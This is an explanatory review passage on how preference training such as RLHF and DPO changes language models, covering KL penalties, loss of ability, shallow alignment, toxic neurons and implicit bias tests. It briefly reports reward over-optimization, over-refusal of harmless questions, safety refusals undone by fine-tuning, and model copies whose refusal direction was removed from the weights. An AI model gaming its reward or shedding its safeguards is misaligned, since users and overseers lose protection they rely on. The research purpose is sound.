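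A weaker penalty may help changes last. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared several values of β in safety training, within a range that preserved helpfulness. Models trained with a smaller β moved further from the reference model and scored higher on safety after later fine-tuning on other tasks. The experiments did not cover stereotypes, but they suggest that keeping β high could also make an improvement easier to undo.

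### Methods that drop the penalty

Most RLHF methods still include a KL penalty, according to Liu and colleagues. The main exceptions are in training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program checks the answer. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the penalty to improve performance. Researchers also remove it from another variant, Dr. GRPO, by setting β to zero, as in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). Li and colleagues report that most current recipes for this kind of training omit the penalty.

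The case for a penalty is weaker in such training, because a program that checks a sum has fewer errors to exploit than a reward model, but some methods still keep it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, describes two of them, REINFORCE++ and a method from the developer of the Kimi models. ProRL also keeps the penalty, to prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that two common forms of the penalty kept training stable when a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters learned from slightly outdated samples of its own answers. Training without a penalty was less stable.

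Some methods that learn from human preferences, such as SimPO, also do without a reference model. DPO rewards a change relative to the reference. With β = 1, it therefore fits the example's preference data perfectly once the odds of the neutral answer have risen fourfold, even though the model still gives the stereotyped answer 69% of the time. SimPO instead compares the new model's probabilities for the two answers, adjusted for length. According to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), the appeal is that training then targets the same probabilities the model uses when it writes.

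Another method, ORPO, drops the reference model and combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's implied reward is unreliable for answers to which the reference model assigns very low probability, which is a further reason to use such methods.

*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that, for answers of equal length, leaving out the reference model is equivalent to using one that gives every answer the same probability. The reference model's 90% lean toward the stereotype then no longer affects the training objective. It can still affect the result, because training starts from a model with that lean and may stop before the model has changed much.

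## The cost in general ability of moving further

A developer who wants to remove a stereotype could lower β and let the model move further from the reference model. But this can damage unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or translation. Researchers call such damage catastrophic forgetting when it results from further training of any kind, and the alignment tax when it results from post-training. Strong optimization of an imperfect reward can also eventually make the answers themselves worse.

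### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues observed the alignment tax in 2022. After RLHF, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. They then mixed in pretraining data, so that the model continued to train on predicting ordinary web text while it learned from the reward model. This reduced the declines on all the tests. InstructGPT now scored above GPT-3 on the common-sense test, but still below it on reading comprehension and translation.

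A stronger KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining data. Even at 100 times its usual weight, the penalty did not fully restore the reading scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. A model can therefore stay close to the reference model and still lose some of its abilities. Mixing in pretraining data has a drawback for bias, though, because it trains the model further on the kind of text from which it learned the stereotypes.

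Reward over-optimization is a separate problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the scores from the small model kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

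Moving further does not reliably reduce bias, even if the developer accepts some loss of ability. Most of the reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested favored gender stereotypes, and optimizing harder against one of them would probably strengthen those stereotypes.

### Predicting what a model forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers and others with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty.

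Each method has settings that trade new skill against old, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared each method's best results. They gave the language models six unrelated tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning did similarly well on the new task only when they also lost a substantial part of those abilities. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop in performance on other tasks. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same tradeoff under supervised fine-tuning.

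To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller network that they could train to completion hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind. For a picture of a 4, "2" and "8" were both correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

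With both training methods, the KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%, and some large weight changes caused no forgetting. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

This is a correlation, so the researchers constructed a dataset to test the explanation. Many sets of labels would make the network perfectly accurate at telling odd digits from even ones, and the researchers calculated the set that kept it closest to its original answers. Suppose the original network labels a picture "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20%, and an odd digit the remaining 20%. The closest correct labels drop the odd digits and keep "4" three times as common as "2". Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement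 learning did. The answers the network learned to give, rather than the method that taught them, apparently protected its old abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the model learning from its own answers. This training mostly changes how likely the model is to give answers it already gives, while training on answers written by someone else can move it arbitrarily far from where it started. They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting model.

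In theory, a training method that preserves a model's abilities by changing the model little also preserves any bias that doesn't affect the reward, just as the KL penalty does. Such a method is therefore a poor tool for removing covert bias.

These results don't show that preference training is safe for general abilities. *RL's Razor* used rewards for correct answers, and InstructGPT lost abilities under reinforcement learning from human preferences. *RL's Razor* also tested SimPO, which learns from pairs of answers written in advance, and it forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

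### A less regular relation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same main result in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzle raised the larger Llama model's puzzle score by 25.5 points and lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points, and the average on the other tasks rose slightly.

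But they found a looser link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergences and the least forgetting. However, of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one that moved the model further sometimes caused less forgetting.

In individual runs, a model's divergence from its starting point was only loosely linked to how much general ability it lost. One small Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 after supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge and lost 14 points on other tasks. When trained on the puzzle with reinforcement learning instead, the same model had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. Divergences on different tasks are hard to compare, partly because longer answers tend to produce larger ones, and Chen and colleagues estimated each from only 100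 examples. Still, a developer could not work out how much ability a model has lost from its divergence alone.

The KL penalty also did not explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Removing it made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues got much of the same protection against forgetting from supervised fine-tuning by having the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Both teams therefore point to training on the model's own recent answers as the explanation.

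This protection has limits. In a simplified simulation, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the target behavior was far from anything the model already did. That could matter for bias if the model almost never gives the neutral answer.

### Choosing data and projecting gradients

Two attempts from 2026 to reduce the alignment tax suggest that a good part of it is avoidable. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, changed which preference pairs the model learns from. Their method gives each pair a risk score based on three features:

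- how strongly the reference model already favors one of the two answers, per token
- how much the answers differ in length
- how closely the pair's vocabulary resembles that of general ability tests

The first two features mainly predicted forgetting, and the third predicted how little the model would learn about people's preferences. The researchers kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk and trained two models on them with DPO. They measured general ability as the average score on five tests, and alignment as the share of new pairs in which a model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after training on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

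| Training data | Llama: ability | Llama: alignment | Qwen: ability | Qwen: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −5.42 | +8.67 | −1.49 | +8.06 |
| Random 5% | −1.08 | +7.00 | −0.70 | +3.46 |
| Selected 5% | −0.93 | +10.82 | −0.13 | +8.37 |

Llama kept more of its general ability almost entirely because it was trained on less data, since a random 5% preserved almost as much as the selected 5%. Careful selection mainly improved alignment. Selection made more difference to ability on the helpfulness data, where Llama lost 0.86 points with selected pairs and 2.09 with random ones.

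The method could make bias harder to reduce. If the reference model strongly favors a stereotyped answer and a labeler rejects it, the pair gets a higher risk score, because overturning a strong preference takes a large change. The developer may then discard the pairs that would correct the model most. Kim and colleagues did not measure bias, but their settings for Llama lessen this problem by penalizing such pairs only a third as much as pairs where the model already ranks the answers as the labeler does.

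Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, changed the safety updates without changing the training data. Their method calculates gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust a model's weights, on 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. It then removes the part of each safety update that lies along those directions. For example, if a safety update would move two weights by 3 and 4, and general ability depends only on the first, the method cancels the 3 and keeps the 4. It recalculates the ability gradients every few steps because they change as the model does.

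The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and evaluated them on ten tests of safety and ability. Adding gradient projection raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama.

These averages are a poor guide to the alignment tax because they combine relative changes in very different scores. About 70% of Qwen's 42.7% comes from one safety test, on which its refusal rate rose from 16% to 64%. On individual tests, ordinary safety training cut Qwen's instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.9, and projection brought it back to 64.0. Its score on a test of short factual questions fell from 3.3 to 0.5 and recovered to 3.0 with projection. Projection did not improve the general knowledge score, which was 72.1 without it and 70.6 with it.

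Sun and colleagues also tried a simple version of InstructGPT's remedy, mixing in general data. In a comparison using only supervised fine-tuning, training with mixed data took just over four hours, compared with just under three for projection and just under two for ordinary training.

### Unequal costs across languages

Measuring the loss in general ability only in English can miss what users of other languages lose. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared the losses from safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. It used harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

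Measuring the safety cost requires comparing each model with and without safety training, but developers rarely release versions without it. The study therefore compared four released models with altered copies, from which someone had removed the direction in the weights that controls refusal. GPT-5-mini judged which version gave the more helpful answer. The safety cost is how often the altered copy won, with partial credit when the two answers were close.

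On average, the loss of general ability was 19.3 percentage points greater outside English than in English for Gemma 3, 10.9 points greater for Qwen2.5, and only 0.6 points greater for Llama 3.3. For Qwen3, it was 10.3 points smaller. The researchers conclude that speakers of other languages consistently lose more, but this holds for only two of the four models. They attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English, which gives speakers of other languages fuller answers but less protection.

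Longer answers explain part of the gap, which shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5 among pairs of similar length. Refusals explain another part, but the safety-trained versions also gave less practical or less complete answers to questions they did not refuse.

"Cost" is also a slightly misleading name. In a check on three of the models, the safety-trained versions won more often than the altered ones in all four languages tested, winning 68% of the time in English and 56% in Korean. Korean speakers therefore got a smaller advantage from the safety-trained versions than English speakers did, but they were not worse off with them overall.

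To check whether the altered copies had caused the pattern, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model that differed only in whether they saw 20,000 English safety examples. The loss of general ability was greater in English than in the other languages, as it was for the large Qwen3 model.

A loss of general ability that is larger in some languages than in others is itself a form of bias. A developer might train a model to stop insulting Koreans and in doing so leave Korean speakers with vaguer answers than English speakers get. The study covered languages, not dialects, so it does not show whether speakers of African American English are affected similarly.

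### Does removing bias require a loss of ability?

The claim that preference training only hides bias depends partly on this tradeoff. According to this argument, removing an association everywhere would take a large change to the model, which would damage its general ability, so developers stop early and leave much of the bias in place.

Removing a common stereotype requires a large change in the model's answers to the prompts that evoke it. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the stereotyped answer about Italians falls from 90% to about 0.001%. The KL divergence is 2.3 in the direction that RLHF penalizes. It is about 10 in the other direction, which weights answers by how often the original model gave them and which best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*.

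But most prompts have nothing to do with Italians. If one prompt in 1,000 evokes the stereotype and the model's other answers stay the same, the average divergence in that second direction is only about 0.01. It would be much larger if a developer trained only on such prompts, and the relation in *RL's Razor* might then predict some forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues established that relation for tasks with correct answers, though, and Chen and colleagues found that a large divergence can come with almost no loss of general ability.

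A better argument for the tradeoff is that some associations are also knowledge. Most nurses are women, and a model that no longer connected women with nursing at all would get that fact wrong. If the same weights support both the fact and the assumption that a particular nurse must be a woman, it may be hard to train away one without the other. This argument is plausible for some stereotypes, but it gives no reason to expect worse arithmetic or translation.

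To test directly whether removing bias itself reduces general ability, researchers could train several copies of one model on preference pairs aimed at bias, using a different value of β for each. They would train other copies on unrelated pairs until those copies had moved equally far from the original model. They would then measure every copy's overt bias, its covert bias in dialect tests and decisions, and its general ability, including factual knowledge about groups. If removing bias does reduce general ability, the copies with the least bias should have lost more ability than the comparison copies at the same distance.

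None of the studies above ran this experiment. Sun and colleagues came closest, because one of their safety tests measured how often a model refused questions that invite stereotypes. The table shows their results for Llama after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Version of Llama | Refusals of stereotype questions | Instruction following | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 89.9% | 67.3 | 71.1 |
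| Ordinary safety training | 72.6% | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With gradient projection | 88.1% | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| With general data mixed in | 94.4% | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| With low-rank adaptation | 58.1% | 16.8 | 61.2 |

The results suggest that reducing bias does not require losing ability. If it did, the versions that refused most often should have lost the most ability, but the version that lost the most refused least often. The version with general data refused more often than the original and followed instructions far better than the ordinary safety-trained model.

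Refusal rates are a weak measure of bias, however. A model that answers a stereotype question by correcting its premise scores worse than one that refuses. Refusal rates also miss bias expressed as praise, since a model could refuse every insult about one group and still reserve its compliments for another. According to *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), models were 4 to 10 times as likely to refuse to assign a harmful trait to a marginalized group as a positive trait to a privileged one.

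## How deeply preference training changes a model

The claim that preference training works only on the surface can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Training changes only the first words of an answer.
- The internal features that produced the old behavior remain in the model.
- The old behavior returns in new contexts.

A model can fit one of these descriptions but not another. For example, training might change only how answers begin and still keep a model from insulting people, whatever the context, because the rest of an answer usually follows from its opening.

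### Comparing two models word by word

The KL divergence between two models over a whole answer is the sum of their divergences at each token. Researchers measure the divergence at one token by giving both models the same prompt and the same beginning of an answer, then comparing their probabilities for the next token.

Suppose the stereotyped answer about Italians at work always begins with "Italians" and the neutral one with "Work". In the earlier example with β = 0.5, training raises the share of neutral answers from 10% to 64%, which gives a divergence of 0.86 from the reference model. If the trained model continues each opening exactly as the reference model would, all of that divergence comes from the first word and none from later words. The change is then as shallow as this measure allows, but it still cuts stereotyped answers from 90% to 36%.

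*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the chat version of Llama 2 with its base model on 1,000 prompts. The chat model wrote answers using its most probable token at each step, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked that token. The base model also ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone or introduce a refusal. The two models also agreed more as an answer went on.

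Lin and colleagues concluded that this training mainly teaches a style, while the knowledge comes from the base model. But two of the three trained models they studied had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about preference training. The base model was also given the text the trained model had written so far at every step, and might have written something quite different without it.

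Counting positions also gives every word the same weight. If training changes one word in a twelve-word sentence from "lazy" to "diligent", 92% of the positions stay the same.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics is a clear example of a change that is small by this count but important. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters before and after such training. There was almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with another method. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only reason most words stay the same. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), many of the tokens that changed under GRPO involved calculation, constraints and decisions rather than style.

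### Why early words change most

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of preference training by comparing a Llama 3 model after DPO with the fine-tuned model DPO started from. The divergence between the two models was high for the first tokens of an answer and fell as the answer continued.

Researchers suspected that the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one usually appears early, so they cut off the ends of answers in several preference datasets. A reward model trained on the first half of each answer in one dataset scored 75.9% on RewardBench, the same as one trained on full answers. The pattern also held for answers written by people.

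But half an answer is much longer than its first few words. When Qi and colleagues kept only the first quarter of each answer, DPO gave no improvement. The model's win rate against a standard opponent was 21.1%, compared with 21.5% before training and 24.9% after training on full answers.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute the pattern to the order in which a model writes. They assume the usual training objective, a sum of one term per token. Early tokens influence the prediction of every later token, so the weights that handle them receive adjustments from many terms. Later tokens influence fewer predictions, and Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal also weakens as it passes through a longer context.

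On harmful requests, they found that the divergence between a Llama 3.1 base model and its assistant version fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on. This fits their explanation but does not test it, because they measured how much the models differed at each position, not how strong the training signal was there. Pretraining loss is also a sum of one term per token, yet pretraining teaches models to predict late words well, so position alone is unlikely to be the main cause.

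Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a more convincing reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. The base model often needs little training on the later words. When a developer trains a model to imitate an answer, the push on each correct token's score is 1 minus the token's current probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. Once the answer reads "I'm sorry, but I", the base model may already give the next word a probability of 99%, so the push is only 0.01. In DPO, the pushes have the same form but are multiplied by a factor that is the same for the whole answer.

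Their theorem, from June 2026, states that training leaves the probabilities of late words close to those of the base model. It rests on these assumptions:

- Beyond some point in every training answer, the base model is almost certain of each next token.
- The developer uses supervised fine-tuning or DPO, starting from the base model and taking a fixed number of sufficiently small steps.
- The training signal and the sensitivity of the model's probabilities to changes in its weights stay within fixed limits.

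The theorem assumes that training gets the early words right, and it does not cover reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The first assumption is also much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token settled at around 0.5, which leaves a training signal of 0.5. They acknowledge the gap and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary text, where many wordings are possible. Their data therefore support the claim that the signal is weaker for late words, but not that it almost disappears.

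In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) analyzed the RLHF objective with a harm score in place of the reward and proved that the training signal at each position depends on how much the choice of the next word changes the expected harm of the finished answer. Once the earlier words determine whether the answer is harmful, later words receive no signal. The first few words of a refusal often determine this, so the training signal is concentrated there.

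Whether an answer contains a stereotype may not be settled until well after its first word. Suppose a model begins with "Work" 10% of the time, and those answers are always harmless. Otherwise it writes "Italians are charming but", followed by "lazy" or "busy" with equal probability. Young measures a position's importance by how much of the variance in harm it explains. If answers ending in "lazy" score 1 for harm and all others score 0, the first word explains a variance of 0.0225 and the last word explains 0.225, ten times as much.

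So Young's proof does not imply that preference training misses stereotypes late in an answer. The theorem of Lyu and colleagues does not imply this either, because a base model that gives "lazy" and "busy" similar probabilities is not almost certain of the next word. Under both accounts, the training signal at that word can be strong, provided raters object to "lazy". Only the explanation from Bach and colleagues predicts a weak signal there simply because the word comes late.

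### The neurons behind toxic text

A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and passes this through a series of layers. Many of these layers contain thousands of neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the state. Each neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the state, scaled by how strongly it responds, which makes some words more likely and others less.

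In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that promote toxic text in GPT-2 medium, a small early model. They used about 560,000 labeled comments to find a direction in the model's internal state that separates toxic text from other text. They then picked the 128 neurons whose additions to that state pointed most closely in that direction. Several of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

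Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the weights had barely changed, including those of the toxic neurons. Small changes spread over the earlier layers had shifted the internal state so that these neurons activated less. When the researchers made a few of the neurons easier to activate, toxicity went back up to 0.458, so the neurons still worked.

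Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass the toxic neurons. They suspected that the pull toward the reference model had kept the changes small and spread out, but did not test this.

Later work supports the finding that the old features remain but revises the explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models with two to eight billion parameters. In each pretrained model, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to the levels seen after DPO. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO did, so bypassing these neurons does not explain most of the improvement. In Llama 3.1, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing these neurons alone lowered it only to 0.488.

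The rest of the improvement came from small shifts in activity across all the neurons in these layers. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity, and the others moved it toward it. DPO also strengthened the effect of neurons that work against toxic text, which the earlier explanation had left out. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the neurons that moved the state away from toxicity, two of the four models became less toxic than they were after DPO.

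Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model might bring them back. The unchanged weights are good evidence that the capabilities remain. The evidence that they are easy to bring back is weaker, because a change spread over many neurons might also survive damage to a few of them. The change may not be spread out in every model. *Alignment may be localized* reports that preference training in at least one model worked mainly through a few middle layers.

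DPO can also change a model's internal representations. *The Value Axis* (2026) studied a direction in the model's internal state that reflects whether the model is on the right track. Researchers trained 50 models with DPO, each to prefer a different word. In 44 of them, the preferred word ranked highest along this direction more often than before training, and the average increase across all 50 was 15.2 percentage points. But moving an option along this direction did not make a model choose it more often, so the change may accompany the new preference without causing it.

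### Whether the old behavior returns

Old features matter in practice only if something reactivates them. Refusals can be fragile in this respect. Bach and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 model's harmfulness score rose from 1.4 to 25.5 after ordinary further training on general instructions.

There is similar evidence for gender bias. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models on examples of behavior that was good in one context, then tested them in another where it was inappropriate. Failure rates on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Further fine-tuning can therefore easily undo a low rate of biased answers. But the researchers attribute the failures to the models applying the newly learned behavior in the wrong context, so the results do not necessarily mean that an earlier bias has returned.

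The same uncertainty affects an earlier study, *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), which measured favorable language about a speaker's own group and hostile language about other groups. Models with instruction and preference training showed less of this bias. Further training on partisan American social media posts made models about five times as hostile to outsiders on average. But those posts are hostile, so the models could have learned the hostility from them.

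Other effects of post-training are hard to reverse. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models answer questions about attitudes more kindly than people do. Changing the language or wording of the prompt altered the size of this slant but did not remove it. Even when told to play antisocial, selfish characters, three models still scored no lower than the human average on social desirability, helpfulness to others or aversion to harm. The study attributes this to RLHF. If that is right, the effects of preference training can last across many contexts, at least in what models say about attitudes.

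Covert bias might be harder to find in a model that gives kind answers in every role, because the model will look unprejudiced whenever someone asks about its attitudes.

### From toxic language to social bias

Most evidence on early words concerns refusals, and most evidence on neurons concerns toxic language. Social bias is often harder to locate than either. A swear word is offensive in most sentences, while "warm" is a compliment that becomes biased only if the model uses it for some groups in place of "competent". Yang and colleagues expect DPO to affect biased text through similar groups of neurons, but they leave testing this to future work.

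DPO may also not work as well on bias. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as adding roughly the same shift to the model's internal state whatever the prompt, although this description is exact only for the choice between two tokens at the point where two answers diverge. A shift away from insults could help every group at once, but a uniform shift could not by itself make a model describe Italians as more competent and another group as less competent, because that requires different changes in different contexts.

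Suppose an employer asks a chatbot for reference letters for Marco and James, who have identical records. Both letters begin "I am pleased to recommend", but the model then calls Marco warm and James rigorous. Preference training could have made both openings more polite without affecting the adjectives. This is plausible because Lin and colleagues found that content words were mostly the base model's first choice, though they did not compare descriptions of different people. In Young's analysis, the adjectives would receive a training signal only if the score depended on them, and few raters would object to "warm".

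If the employer instead asks for a rating from 1 to 10, the first word is the whole answer, so training that changed only first words could still change the rating.

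## Word association tests and the internal representation of race

People can give unprejudiced answers to direct questions and still treat groups differently. To study this, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. It measures how fast a person sorts words with two keys. In one round, the left key stands for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Most people sort faster in the first round, and the difference in speed indicates how strongly they associate flowers with pleasant things. To study racial bias, researchers replace the flowers and insects with names or faces of people from two racial groups.

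People who report egalitarian views often show a bias on the test, and psychologists disagree about why. Some take the score as a sign of unconscious prejudice. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) favor the explanation that people absorb associations between things that tend to occur together around them, regardless of what they believe. Since language models seem to learn stereotypes in a similar way, researchers adapted the test for them.

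### Replacing speed with choices

A model's response time reveals little about its associations, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, measured choices instead. Their prompt contains a list of words and two labels, and the model has to write one of the labels after each word. In one case, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" after 14 school subjects. It wrote "girl" after five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

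score = share of "girl" subjects that are humanities + share of "boy" subjects that are sciences − 1

Here that gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and random choices average 0. GPT-4 scored 1 when the labels were "white" and "black". It wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony". Yet on BBQ, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of the questions that could not be answered from the scene.

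Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. Race produced the strongest bias, followed by gender, health and religion. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones. However, the models linked gay people with positive words.

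All eight were finished models. The results therefore show that such associations exist after post-training, but not whether post-training had weakened or strengthened them.

### What the word test measures

The word test gives the model no neutral option and plenty of time to notice what the categories are. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of test to 40 native Dutch speakers to see how people handle it. Straattaal is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families. Participants matched Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with or without a migration background.

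The participants' average score was 0.84, and 100 of the 160 completed tests were fully stereotyped. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that people probably recognized the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence of an unconscious attitude in a person or a concealed one in a model.

Of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80 and Qwen3-30B only 0.05. When the prompt named the language varieties and the ethnic backgrounds, the scores rose by about 0.36. If training had stopped the models from expressing this association whenever ethnicity came up, the scores should have fallen. But linking Straattaal with migrant families can simply be factual knowledge about the origins of its words, so developers may never have tried to train it away.

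A word can also acquire positive or negative associations unrelated to any group. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) connects implicit bias to the words that usually appear near a given word. For example, "cause" is neutral in itself, but people mostly write about causing damage or illness. "Restore" tends to appear near words like "peace" and "health". Apsel and Jones found that models rated such words about equally when asked directly, but on the word test they tended to pair "restore" and similar words with pleasant things and "cause" and similar words with unpleasant ones. Researchers find the same split between direct and indirect answers for race, but the split for these words involves no prejudice.

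Apsel and Jones also ran 15 of the stereotype tests on models with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning did not reduce the scores for words like "cause" in any of the models, so its effect was apparently specific to stereotypes.

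The effect also varied between stereotypes. It was largest for race and guilt, and close to zero for skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest the skin tone effect was so small because "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people. If so, training against stereotypes may take effect only when the model treats a word as referring to a group.

### Llama 3 before and after post-training

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Aligned but Blind* using the words "black" and "white", which can refer to races or colors. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs, each with a word-pairing prompt and a plain question. In the word-pairing prompt, the model assigns "black" and "white" to two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", using each label once. In the plain question, it rates how far it agrees with a statement such as "black is more related to grenade". The word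 lists covered weapons and everyday objects, guilt and innocence, and unpleasant and pleasant adjectives.

They gave the prompts to the base and finished versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often each version gave the answer biased against "black".

| Type of prompt | Unbiased result | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
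| Word pairings | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the biased answers to plain questions, but it made biased word pairings much more common. Training therefore did more than hide the bias, since hiding it would have left the pairings about as common as before.

Part of the increase may have occurred because the finished model follows instructions better. Suppose the base model had the same association as the finished model, but acted on it in only 34% of the prompts and chose at random in the rest. Its rate of biased pairings would be 0.34 × 91.4% + 0.66 × 50%, or about 64%, which is what Sun and colleagues measured. The 49.6% on the plain questions is also close to what random answers would produce. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the association became stronger or the model only began to express it more consistently. It also covers all of post-training,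 not just preference training.

### Colors or people

Sun and colleagues also tried two variations of the word-pairing prompts, which help show what the finished model was responding to. When the prompt began by telling the model to consider black and white purely as colors, 93.6% of pairings were biased, almost the same as the 91.4% without this instruction. The figure dropped to 38.5% when they replaced "black" and "white" with first names typical of Black and white Americans, such as DeShawn and Jake.

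Since 50% is neutral, the finished model was somewhat more likely to pair the gun or the guilty word with Jake than with DeShawn. The 91.4% therefore more likely reflects color symbolism than prejudice against Black people, which should have shown up with the names as well. English speakers associate black with death and crime and white with innocence, in phrases such as "black market" and "white lie", and a model can learn these associations from text that has nothing to do with race.

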